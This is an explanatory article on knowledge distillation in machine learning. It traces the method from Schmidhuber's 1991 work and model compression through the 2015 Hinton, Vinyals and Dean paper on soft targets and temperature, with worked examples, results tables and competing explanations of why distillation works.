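# Knowledge distillation in machine learning: the 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, its precursors and its later uses

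## Training one model on another's outputs: the work before 2015

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method for training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and takes a lot of computation to run, and it may be several models working together. The student is usually small enough to run on a phone or in a service with millions of users. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a workshop paper from Google, gave the method its name and its best-known form. By then researchers had been training models on other models' outputs for more than two decades, and not always to get a smaller model.

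### Classifiers and ensembles

Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the logits for a photograph are 4, 2 and −1. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change them.

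Training requires a measure of how wrong these probabilities are. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ, where t is the target. Ordinary training data have hard labels, which give the right class probability 1 and every other class 0. The sum then reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability on the right class, or 0.133 if the photograph shows a cat. A hard label contains no information about whether this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. But the target can be any probability distribution. Papamakarios (2015) points out in *Distilling Model Knowledge* that cross-entropy differs only by a constant from a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, which is zero exactly when they are equal. A teacher's probabilities can therefore replace the labels without changing the loss function.

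A simple way to make a classifier more accurate is to train several and average their predictions. The members of this ensemble tend to make mistakes on different inputs, so averaging corrects many of them. But using an ensemble takes more computation, because every new input has to pass through every member. Papamakarios trained thirty networks to recognise handwritten digits, and together they classified 98.67% of the test digits correctly. The thirty networks have about 16 million adjustable weights in total, though a single network with half a million can do the task nearly as well. A model is trained once but may be used millions of times, which is why Hinton and colleagues thought that ensembles of large networks might need too much computation to offer to the public.

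### Schmidhuber's two networks

The earliest of these systems was designed to help a network retain information over many steps, and it did not involve ensembles. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The training algorithms of the early 1990s worked badly when an event and its consequence were many steps apart. *Adaptive History Compression for Learning to Divide and Conquer* (Schmidhuber, 1991) divided the task between two recurrent networks, the automatizer and the chunker.

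The automatizer receives every input and learns to predict the next one. The chunker receives only the inputs that the automatizer failed to predict. This loses no information, because an input that the automatizer can predict adds nothing new. The chunker's sequence is much shorter than the original, so two events twenty steps apart may be adjacent in it, and the chunker can learn the link between them quickly.

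The next step resembles distillation. The automatizer's error also includes the squared difference between some of its outputs and the chunker's current internal state, including its hidden units. To reduce this difference, the automatizer has to form its own record of the early event. That record improves its predictions of the input, so fewer unexpected inputs reach the chunker. Schmidhuber called this collapsing the two networks into one, and expected that the chunker would ideally "become obsolete after some time".

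Josef Hochreiter, a student in Munich, tested the pair on a toy problem. Each sequence began with either a or x and continued with the same twenty symbols, and at the end one output unit had to show which of the two had started the sequence. A conventional recurrent network had not solved the problem after a million training sequences. With the chunker attached, 13 of 17 runs needed fewer than 5,000 sequences, and none needed more than 35,000. The comparison is rough, because limited computer time ruled out a systematic search for better settings for the conventional network. But the trained automatizer typically stored the first symbol as intended. Its one hidden unit switched on at a, and a strong connection from the unit to itself kept it on until the end.

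Based on this work, Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, an essay he has kept revising since, counts distillation among the methods his group founded in 1990–91. The claim is sound for the basic principle, since one network learned to reproduce what another computed, and the other could then be discarded. But the automatizer copied internal activations, whereas most later students copy only final outputs. In the version Hochreiter tested, both networks trained at the same time, so there was no finished teacher (Schmidhuber described an offline version in a technical report the same year). Copying also did not produce a smaller network, since each had exactly one hidden unit. The aim was to teach a network a skill it could not learn by ordinary training, and work in 2014 returned to that aim.

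### Oracle learning

Menke (2002), in *Artificial Neural Network Simplification Through Oracle Learning*, a master's thesis at Brigham Young University, aimed to produce smaller models. Menke imagined a mobile phone with room for a network of 100 hidden units, when the most accurate network for recognising spoken digits had 800. In oracle learning, the large network, called the oracle, trains on the available labelled speech. It then labels a much bigger stock of unlabelled recordings with its exact outputs, and the small network trains on those labels. If the oracle's outputs for one input are 0.27, 0.34, 0.45, 0.89 and 0.29, and the small network's are 0.19, 0.43, 0.30, 0.77 and 0.04, the small network is trained to remove all five differences, including those for the four outputs that are not the oracle's highest.

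Training small networks on the oracle's outputs cut their errors on spoken digits by 15% on average, and on printed and handwritten characters by 11%, compared with networks of the same size trained only on the labelled data. For speech, most of the gain came where labels were scarce. Errors fell by 23% with 150 labelled utterances and 27% with 500, but by 4% with 1,000 and 6% with 4,000. This pattern suggests that much of the benefit came from the extra recordings, since the oracle-trained networks always had more than 15,000 utterances to train on, while the other networks had only the labelled ones.

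Others had already trained one model to copy another, and Menke did not claim to have invented the idea. Pedro Domingos had approximated an ensemble with a single decision tree, and Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik had extracted rules and trees from neural networks. Both methods used hard labels, which give only a single class for each example. Zeng and Martinez had trained a network on the exact probabilities that an ensemble gave to each class, and found that these worked better than hard labels. They had generated artificial inputs from the statistics of the training set, whereas Menke used real unlabelled data.

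### Model compression

Often there are no spare unlabelled data. Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil addressed that case in a 2006 paper that introduced the term "model compression". They built large, accurate ensembles from many kinds of model. They then created a large set of artificial inputs, ran the ensemble on them, and trained a single neural network of modest size on the ensemble's outputs.

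Creating the inputs is difficult. If every attribute were drawn at random, most combinations would be nonsense, and the student would use its limited capacity to copy the ensemble in places where no real input falls. Papamakarios later measured this effect by compressing the thirty digit networks into one with about 41,000 weights, some 400 times fewer. The student reached 97.5% accuracy when trained on the teacher's probabilities for real digits and 92.0% when trained on its probabilities for random noise.

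Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil created new data points with an algorithm called MUNGE, which Bodensteiner describes in full in the master's thesis *Knowledge distillation* (Munich, 2020). For each example, MUNGE finds the nearest neighbour in the data set, then goes through the attributes one by one and exchanges the two examples' values with a fixed swap probability. Categorical values are swapped directly. Each new numerical value is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the other example's value, with a spread equal to the distance between the two values divided by a variance parameter. A higher swap probability and a lower variance parameter therefore scatter the new points more widely.

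For example, suppose MUNGE is given two neighbours, A = (0.20, 0.70, red) and B = (0.30, 0.50, blue), with a swap probability of 0.5 and a variance parameter of 2, and chance picks the first and third attributes. The first values are 0.10 apart, so the spread is 0.10/2 = 0.05. A's new value is drawn from around 0.30 and might be 0.27, and B's is drawn from around 0.20 and might be 0.23. The colours are swapped, and the second attribute stays the same. The results are (0.27, 0.70, blue) and (0.23, 0.50, red), which are new points close to existing ones. MUNGE passes through the whole data set like this as many times as needed, starting each pass from a fresh copy of the original data so that the points do not drift away. The ensemble labels every new point, so the old labels are not used.

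Later authors disagree about what kind of label the 2006 students learned from. Bodensteiner writes that they learned from hard predictions, 0 or 1. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to Be Deep and Convolutional?*, write that model compression collects the teacher's "real-valued scores" and trains the student to mimic them. Caruana co-wrote both this paper and the 2006 one, so its account deserves more weight. The 2016 paper does not specify whether the scores were probabilities or logits. Probabilities seem more likely because many models in the mixed ensemble compute no logits, but this is an inference. Bodensteiner also notes that the 2006 paper gives neither the students' training loss nor their number of layers, which may explain the disagreement.

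The 2006 experiments used eight binary classification tasks and students with 4 to 256 hidden units. Students trained on MUNGE's points did better than students trained on random points. According to Urban and colleagues, the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often as accurate.

Bodensteiner tested the method on 19 more data sets, using single strong models as teachers and their probabilities as labels. On all 19, the student had a lower error rate than a network trained directly on the data, mostly by one to three percentage points. The teacher was still better than the student on 16 of them. On one, a data set of electricity prices, the student was almost ten points worse than the teacher, even though it beat the directly trained network.

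### Shallow students of deep teachers

By 2014 this technique had reached speech recognition in industry. Papamakarios describes how Jinyu Li and colleagues, who wanted recognisers small enough for smartphones, trained small networks to match a large network's probabilities on unlabelled speech, using cross-entropy as the loss. In the same year Jimmy Ba and Caruana used compression to investigate why deep networks, which have many layers between input and output, were beating shallow ones nearly everywhere. One possible explanation was that the functions deep networks learn need depth to express them. The other was that shallow networks could express these functions too, but the usual training failed to find them. If a shallow student could match a deep teacher, the second explanation would be right.

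Ba and Caruana had their students match logits. A confident teacher's probabilities are nearly all on one class. Logits of 9, 4 and −2 become 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00002, and the last two numbers hardly affect the cross-entropy, even though the teacher's scores put those classes six units apart. Ba and Caruana therefore removed the softmax and treated the task as regression. For N inputs x with teacher logits z, the student g minimises the average squared error:

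L = (1/N) Σₙ ‖g(xₙ) − zₙ‖²

An error of one unit now costs the same for an unlikely class as for the likeliest. (Hinton and colleagues later showed that this is a limiting case of their own loss, which softens the probabilities with a setting called temperature.)

A shallow network needs a very wide hidden layer to have as many parameters as a deep one, and wide layers trained slowly. To speed up training, Ba and Caruana put a narrow linear layer between the input and the hidden layer. With 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, a full weight matrix has about 31 million entries. If the inputs first pass through 200 linear units, the two smaller matrices have about 2.6 million entries in total. The extra layer doesn't make the network deeper, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, and the two matrices can be multiplied together after training.

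Unlabelled data mattered for the same reason as in 2006. The transfer set, meaning the inputs used to query the teacher and train the student, needs no human labels and so can be large. Each added input trains the student to match the teacher at one more point, which makes the student less likely to overfit. According to Papamakarios, Ba and Caruana concluded that shallow networks do badly in ordinary training because they overfit.

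Their main test used TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech. They measured the phone error rate, where a phone is a single speech sound.

| Model | Trained on | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Original labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers | Original labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, small mimic | Teacher's logits | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, large mimic | Teacher's logits | 20.0% |
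| Convolutional network | Original labels | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of convolutional networks (the teacher) | Original labels | 18.5% |

The small mimic has one hidden layer and does slightly better than the network with three. A single hidden layer can therefore represent a function that accurate, although training on the original labels had not produced one. The large mimic closes about two thirds of the gap between the shallow network and the teacher, though some of its advantage over the small mimic must come from its size. It still does worse than the single convolutional network. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position of the input, which is most useful for images and matters less for TIMIT.

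The result was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where Ba and Caruana's best student reached 85.8% accuracy against 89.0% for its teacher. Urban and colleagues list three problems with the comparison. The student was not purely shallow, since it needed a convolutional layer to reach that accuracy. It had 70 million parameters, more than thirty times as many as a single network in the teacher. The teacher was also several percentage points less accurate than the best models of the time.

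Urban and colleagues repeated the experiment without these faults. Their teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each, was 93.8% accurate. They stored its logits for a large set of randomly shifted, cropped and recoloured training images, and trained every student on that set. They used an automatic search to tune the learning rate, layer widths and other settings for each design, because badly chosen settings can also make a student fail. The table compares the accuracy of students with 10 million and 31.6 million parameters with that of networks of the same design trained on hard labels.

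| Student | Hard labels, 10M | Teacher's logits, 10M | Teacher's logits, 31.6M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | – | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | – | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | – | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.6% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 88.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 91.2% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
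| 4 convolutional layers | 91.75% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

No student without convolutional layers reached 75% accuracy, and adding non-convolutional layers beyond the second or third did not help. Extra parameters did not make up for missing depth either, since a student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters did slightly worse than one with two such layers and 1 million parameters (87.7% against 87.9%). The TIMIT finding therefore does not carry over to images, at least for networks of these sizes. Learning from the teacher still beat learning from hard labels in every design with results for both, by 2.7 points with one convolutional layer and by less than one point with four. It also made some reduction in depth possible, as students with four convolutional layers came within 0.2 points of the best single network with eight, although the students had about twice as many parameters.

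## How the 2015 method works: soft targets and temperature

A confident teacher puts nearly all of its probability on one class. This problem had led Ba and Caruana to match logits, and Hinton and colleagues started from it too. Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits and is almost always right. It might give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another image of a 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but a student that swapped them for the first image would have a loss only about 0.000007 higher than one that matched them.

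Hinton calls this information dark knowledge. *Dark knowledge*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gives the example of a photograph of a dog. The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 to dog, 0.1 to cat, 10⁻⁶ to cow and 10⁻⁹ to car. This ranks the wrong answers sensibly, but the probabilities for cow and car are too small to matter in training. The 2015 method makes these small probabilities larger before using them to train the student.

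### Temperature

The method adds one number to the softmax, the temperature T, which divides every logit:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the logits, so the probabilities move closer together. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) uses a teacher with logits of 10, 20 and 30 to show how much information is obscured by the softmax. The same logits can also illustrate the effect of temperature.

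| Temperature | Logits divided by T | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 0.000000002, 0.00005, 0.99995 |
| 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 |

At T = 1 the third class is about 22,000 times as probable as the second, and at T = 10 it is 2.7 times as probable. The order of the classes is the same at every temperature. As T grows, the distribution approaches uniform, and as T approaches zero, it approaches a hard label for the top class.

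Hinton and colleagues expected soft targets with the probability well spread out to provide more information per training example than hard labels do. They also expected the gradient (the direction and size of the correction to the student) to vary less from one example to the next. The student can therefore often train on less data than the teacher needed, and with a much higher learning rate.

### The training procedure

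Distillation starts with a trained teacher and a transfer set, which can be unlabelled data or simply the teacher's own training set. The teacher processes each input at a high temperature, and its output is the soft target. If the teacher is an ensemble, its members' probabilities can be averaged directly or by taking the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging their logits. The student processes the same input at the same temperature, and training reduces the cross-entropy between the two distributions. If the true labels are available, a second cross-entropy compares the student's output at T = 1 with the hard label. Writing H(t, q) for the cross-entropy of a prediction q with a target t, the combined loss is

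L = T² · H(p at T, q at T) + λ · H(y, q at 1)

where p is the teacher's distribution, q the student's, y the hard label and λ a weight. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

The student must use the teacher's temperature during training because otherwise it would learn the wrong logits. At T = 10, the teacher above produces the soft target (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). A student that matches this target at T = 10 learns logits 10 units apart, like the teacher's, so at T = 1 both give the third class a probability of 0.99995. A student that matched the same target at T = 1 would learn logits only one unit apart. It would still pick the third class, but with a probability of 0.67. The difference matters when another program uses the probabilities. In speech recognition, for example, a decoder combines them with the likelihood of each word sequence.

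The loss includes a hard-label term because a small student usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and Hinton and colleagues found that it helps if the remaining error leans towards the right answer. They also tried using the labels to modify the soft targets, which worked less well than adding a second loss. The best results generally came with a considerably lower weight on the hard-label term. According to the slides, this is because the soft targets produce much smaller gradients, which the hard-label gradients would otherwise outweigh.

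Later experiments suggest that the hard-label term is optional. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) varied the balance between the two losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test accuracy rose as they shifted weight from the hard labels to the soft targets, so they dropped the hard labels for the rest of their experiments. Their teacher was well trained, though, and the hard labels may help more when the teacher is often wrong.

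### The gradient, and logit matching as a special case

The factor T² in the loss comes from the gradient. For one training example, let the student have logits z and the teacher logits v, and let q and p be their probabilities at temperature T. The soft loss is C = −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ, and the definition of the softmax gives

log qⱼ = zⱼ/T − log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

If zᵢ changes slightly, the first term changes at a rate of 1/T when j = i and not at all otherwise. The second term, before its minus sign, changes at a rate of qᵢ/T for every j. Weighting these rates by the teacher's probabilities, which sum to one, gives

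∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

Training lowers the student's logit for a class if the student gives that class more probability than the teacher does, and raises it if the student gives less.

When T is large compared with the logits, zᵢ/T is small, and exp(x) is close to 1 + x for small x. With N classes, the gradient becomes approximately

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (1/T) · [(1 + zᵢ/T)/(N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T) − (1 + vᵢ/T)/(N + Σⱼ vⱼ/T)]

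Now suppose that both sets of logits have been centred, meaning that their mean has been subtracted so that they sum to zero. Both denominators are then N, the ones cancel, and

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²)

Apart from the constant 1/(NT²), this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², the squared error between the logits. Distillation therefore becomes Ba and Caruana's logit regression at very high temperatures.

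The example shows how high the temperature has to be. The student's three logits are all equal, so it gives each class a probability of 1/3. The teacher's logits are 10, 20 and 30, which become −10, 0 and 10 when centred. The table gives the gradient for the first class.

| Temperature | Exact gradient | Approximate gradient | Exact gradient × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 3.33 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.0243 | 0.0333 | 2.43 |
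| 100 | 0.000327 | 0.000333 | 3.27 |

The approximation is wrong by a factor of ten at T = 1 and more than a third too high at T = 10, where the temperature is no larger than the largest centred logit. At T = 100, it is within 2% of the exact value.

The last column shows why the soft loss needs the factor T². The hard-label loss always uses T = 1, so its gradient doesn't depend on the temperature. Without the factor, raising T from 10 to 100 would make the soft gradient 74 times smaller, and the hard-label loss would dominate training. With the factor, the soft gradient grows by only about a third. Hinton and colleagues say the factor keeps the balance between the two losses "roughly unchanged" as the temperature varies. This is true at high temperatures, but between T = 1 and T = 10 the soft gradient in this example rises sevenfold even with the factor, so anyone comparing low temperatures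 may have to adjust λ as well.

### What centring discards

Subtracting the mean from the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but removes information about the logits' overall level. Ba and Caruana compare a teacher's logits of 10, 20 and 30 for one input with −10, 0 and 10 for another. The probabilities are identical at every temperature, yet they thought it clear that the teacher had "learned internally to model these two cases very differently". Unlike a student trained by distillation, a student that regresses on raw logits has to reproduce this difference.

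Kim and colleagues repeated the derivation without centring the logits. The limit then contains an extra term that cancels any difference between the student's mean logit and the teacher's, so the loss does not constrain the student's mean. In their experiments the teacher's logits summed to nearly zero, while the student's sum moved further from zero as the temperature rose. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) proves that distillation and logit matching are equivalent if the temperature is infinite and the two networks start with equal mean logits.

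The lost information seems to matter little. Kim and colleagues trained five students of different sizes on CIFAR-100, by distillation at several temperatures and by direct regression on the logits. Regression tied with the best distilled version for one student and beat it by 0.03 to 0.31 percentage points for the other four. Some of that advantage could come from other differences between the two losses at finite temperatures.

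### Choosing a temperature

At lower temperatures, classes with very negative logits have almost no influence on the student. Suppose the teacher's logits are again 10, 20 and 30 and the student's are 15, 20 and 30, so the student's error is on the least likely class. The gradient on that logit, multiplied by T², is about 0.5 at T = 10 but only about 0.0000003 at T = 1, so training at T = 1 may never correct the error.

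Ignoring the teacher's very negative logits may be an advantage. Training the teacher with cross-entropy at T = 1 hardly constrains these logits, so they could be mostly noise, and a small student that had to copy them would use up limited capacity. But they may also contain some of the dark knowledge that distillation is meant to transfer. Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. For students with only 30 units per layer, and about a hundredth of the teacher's weights, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. They took this as strong evidence that ignoring the very negative logits can help when the student is much too small to copy everything.

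Kim and colleagues found no such peak at intermediate temperatures for their smallest student. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% at T = 1 to 74.9% at T = 5, 75.2% at T = 20 and 75.5% in the infinite limit. The student was probably too large, relative to the task, for the noise to matter. But when they put wrong labels into the training data, distillation at a low temperature did better than logit regression. This fits the idea that a student that copies the teacher's logits exactly also copies its mistakes.

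The best temperature also depends on how the student is trained. In *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, Frank and Davis (2026) tested nine temperatures from 1 to 40 with two teachers, two students and two image data sets, and varied the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the batch size and the length of training. With plain stochastic gradient descent, low temperatures did much better in short training runs and high ones did better in long runs. Larger batches delayed the point at which high temperatures overtook low ones. The AdamW optimizer was much less sensitive to temperature. In the longest runs, accuracy mostly rose from T = 1 to T = 10 and then levelled off, although most earlier work had tried only values from 1 to 5. At T = 10 these teachers' average outputs were almost uniform, with the top class less than 0.01 above the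 others, but the remaining differences still helped the students.

Frank and Davis also compared the 2015 loss with seven later methods, several of which adjust the temperature during training or rescale the logits. None did consistently better. Language-model distillation often leaves temperature out, which is equivalent to setting T = 1. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) traces this to 2016 work by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush, who got their best results at T = 1. Researchers kept that value in most later methods without testing others.

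### Results on digits and speech

The main MNIST experiment used a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Hinton and colleagues trained it on all 60,000 training images, with strong regularization to reduce overfitting. They used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and shifted the images by up to two pixels, among other measures. The student had two hidden layers of 800 units, and its only regularization was matching the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20.

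| Network | Test errors |
|---|---|
| Small network, hard labels only | 146 |
| Large network (the teacher) | 67 |
| Small network, distilled at T = 20 | 74 |

Distillation therefore removed 72 of the 79 extra errors. The student saw no shifted images, so anything it gained from them must have come through the teacher's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues also left whole digits out of the transfer set, and the results are relevant to why soft targets help. The experiment is only a modest test of compression, because the student has slightly more than half as many weights as the teacher. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the 146 errors come from a small network trained without dropout or shifted images, and either would probably have reduced them without a teacher.

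The slides also report a variant that doesn't need an already trained teacher. Ten smaller digit-recognition networks trained separately made about 158 errors each on average, and their ensemble made 143. When each network also had to match the group's average prediction during training, the individual average fell to 126 errors and the ensemble's total to 120.

The baseline for the speech experiment was a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model in Android voice search, with eight hidden layers and about 85 million parameters. The model assigns each short frame of audio to one of 14,000 sound categories, and a decoder turns these predictions into words. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies on about 2,000 hours of English speech. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, but this was enough for the ensemble to beat any one of them. They then distilled the ensemble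 into a single model of the same size as the baseline, with a relative weight of 0.5 on the hard labels.

| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (baseline) | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Single distilled model | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled model keeps about six sevenths of the ensemble's gain in frame accuracy while needing a tenth of the computation. The gain in word error rate is much smaller, which Hinton and colleagues attribute to training the models to classify frames rather than to get words right. The test set had about 23,000 words, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points is about 46 words. The frame accuracies are better evidence that distillation worked. (In a separate experiment, the same model learned from soft targets on 3% of the data.)

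Hinton and colleagues contrast this with the speech work of Jinyu Li's group, which had distilled at T = 1 and closed only 28% of the gap between a small model and a large one. The two results are hard to compare because Li's student was smaller than its teacher, while the Google student was as large as each member of the ensemble and so could be expected to lose less accuracy.

### Specialists for a very large data set

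The third set of experiments used JFT, an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. The existing network had taken about six months to train on many machines, so training ten of them was impractical. Hinton and colleagues instead copied it 61 times and turned each copy into a specialist in 300 classes that the original tended to predict together, such as different kinds of bridge. Each specialist grouped all other classes into a single "dustbin" class. Half of its training images came from its own classes and half from the rest. Training the specialists took days instead of weeks.

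For each new image, the original network picked the most probable class, and the system then used the specialists covering that class to revise the prediction. This raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%, and gains tended to be larger for classes that several specialists covered. But the system had to solve a small optimization problem for every image. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean also acknowledged that they had not yet distilled the specialists back into one network.

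In an interview for Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Jeff Dean recalled that distillation came from wanting to offer users the combined ability of about 50 specialist image models, which were impractical to run together. The published evidence for the method, however, comes from digit and speech recognition.

### Rejection and later standing

The NeurIPS conference rejected the paper in 2014 as "unlikely to have significant impact", according to a post by Dean relayed by Blockchain.News in *AI Model Distillation* (2025). Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* confirms that a conference rejected it, and adds that Vinyals was discouraged and moved on to other topics. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean presented it at a NeurIPS workshop and posted it online in March 2015, but never published it in a journal or a main conference programme.

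By 2025 the 2015 paper had been cited more than 25,000 times, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon were selling distillation as a service. Google also uses the method for its own products. Dean said in the interview that, for several generations in a row, distillation from larger models had made the small, fast "Flash" version of Gemini as good as or better than the previous generation's larger "Pro" version.

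## Why soft targets help, and when they do not

In one experiment to find out how much information soft targets carry, Hinton and colleagues trained the teacher on all ten digits but left every 3 out of the student's transfer set. The student could learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to that class on images of other digits. It made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images. Of these, 133 were on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it recognised 87% of them.

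Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for 3, the fixed number the network adds to that class's logit whatever the input, was much too low. Raising this bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, only 14 of them on 3s. The student then got 98.6% of the 3s right, although its errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. In a harsher version of the experiment, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, and the student got 47.3% of the test set wrong. Reducing its biases for those two digits by 7.6 lowered the error rate to 13.2%.

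Hinton and colleagues tuned both corrections on the test set, which makes the corrected results look better than they should. The effect is probably small, because each correction sets only one number and so leaves little room for overfitting. But choosing the correction for 3s required labelled 3s, so 87% is the fairer estimate of what the student learned from other digits alone.

They also retrained their speech model on 3% of the data, about 20 million examples.

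| Training data | Targets | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Hard | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% | Hard | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% | Soft | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard labels, the model overfitted so badly that the researchers had to stop training early. With soft targets, it settled at 57.0% without early stopping. But the teacher had trained on the full data set, so its soft targets could pass on regularities from the 97% that the student was not trained on. The experiment shows that soft targets carry a lot of information, but it does not explain why they also help a student trained on all of its teacher's data.

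### Four explanations

Hinton attributes the benefit of soft targets to dark knowledge, the information they contain about similarities between classes. A student that learns these similarities also learns how its teacher generalises. If this is the main benefit, soft targets without this information should help much less.

Another possibility is that soft targets act as a regularizer, whatever information they contain. Label smoothing is a common way to stop a network from becoming overconfident. It mixes the hard label y with a uniform distribution over the K classes:

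y′ = (1 − α)y + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives the right class 0.91 and every other class 0.01. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, pointed out that distillation at T = 1 has the same form, because its two losses combine into one cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)y + αp, where p is the teacher's distribution. Label smoothing is therefore distillation from an imaginary teacher that gives every class the same probability, and on this view even a bad teacher should help.

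Menon and colleagues proposed a statistical explanation in 2021. If 70% of people would read a scrawl as a 1 and 30% as a 7, its single training label is in effect a random draw from those probabilities. A student that gives the two classes 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.51 if the label is 1 and 0.92 if it is 7. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is always 0.63, the weighted average of the two. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) explains that this lower variance follows from the law of total variance. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the teacher's outputs serve as estimates. The best teacher is then the one with the best estimates, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that this need not be the most accurate classifier. The benefit should also be largest when there are few training examples, because the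 noise in their labels has less chance to average out.

The fourth explanation applies to ensembles. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) start by observing that an image often contains several features, any one of which is enough to classify it. Wheels, headlights or windows can each identify a car, but a photograph from the front may not show the wheels. Their simplest example has two classes with two features each, where 80% of the images show both features of their class and 20% show only one.

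A network's random starting weights determine which feature of each class it learns. One feature per class is enough to classify 90% of the training images. The network then memorises the other 10% instead of learning the missing features, so it scores 100% on the training set and 90% on new images. An ensemble contains networks that learned different features, so together they recognise all the features.

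The ensemble's soft targets can transfer these features to a student. If a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives the cat class a little probability. A student that can't detect cats' eyes gives that class none, so it must learn the feature to match the ensemble. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for two-layer networks on data with this structure, an ensemble and its student each make at most about a fiftieth of a single network's errors. If real networks behave this way, a student should already have most of the ensemble's features, and averaging several such students should add little.

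### Dark knowledge or regularization

Yuan and colleagues found that even bad teachers help. They trained a ResNet18 network for a single pass through CIFAR-100, after which its accuracy was 15.5%. As a teacher, it still raised the accuracy of a smaller network, MobileNetV2, from 68.4% to 70.7%. A fully trained ResNet18 raised it to 71.1%, so the bad teacher provided 85% of the benefit. Small networks also improved larger ones. With MobileNetV2 as its teacher, ResNet18 rose from 75.9% to 77.3%. Yuan and colleagues also replaced the teacher with a hand-designed distribution that always favoured the right class and contained no information about which classes resemble each other, and this worked about as well as ordinary distillation.

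The bad teacher is weaker evidence than it seems. With 100 classes, 15.5% accuracy is about fifteen times chance, so the teacher may have learned which classes broadly resemble each other. The result also varied between data sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a ResNet18 with 9.4% accuracy improved another small network by only 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.68 for the fully trained version. The hand-designed distribution is stronger evidence for regularization, because it cannot contain dark knowledge.

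Müller, Kornblith and Hinton reported evidence to the contrary in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). They repeated the 2015 digit experiment with two teachers. The first, trained on hard labels with dropout, reproduced the 2015 error rates of 0.67% for the teacher and 0.74% for its student. The second, trained with label smoothing, had a lower error rate of 0.59%, but its student had a higher one of 0.91%. They argued that label smoothing removes information the student would have learned from the teacher. It trains the teacher to place each image equally far from all the wrong classes, so the teacher's outputs no longer show that one 2 looks like a 3 and another like a 7. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputed how general this effect is, having found that teachers trained with label smoothing did not harm their students.

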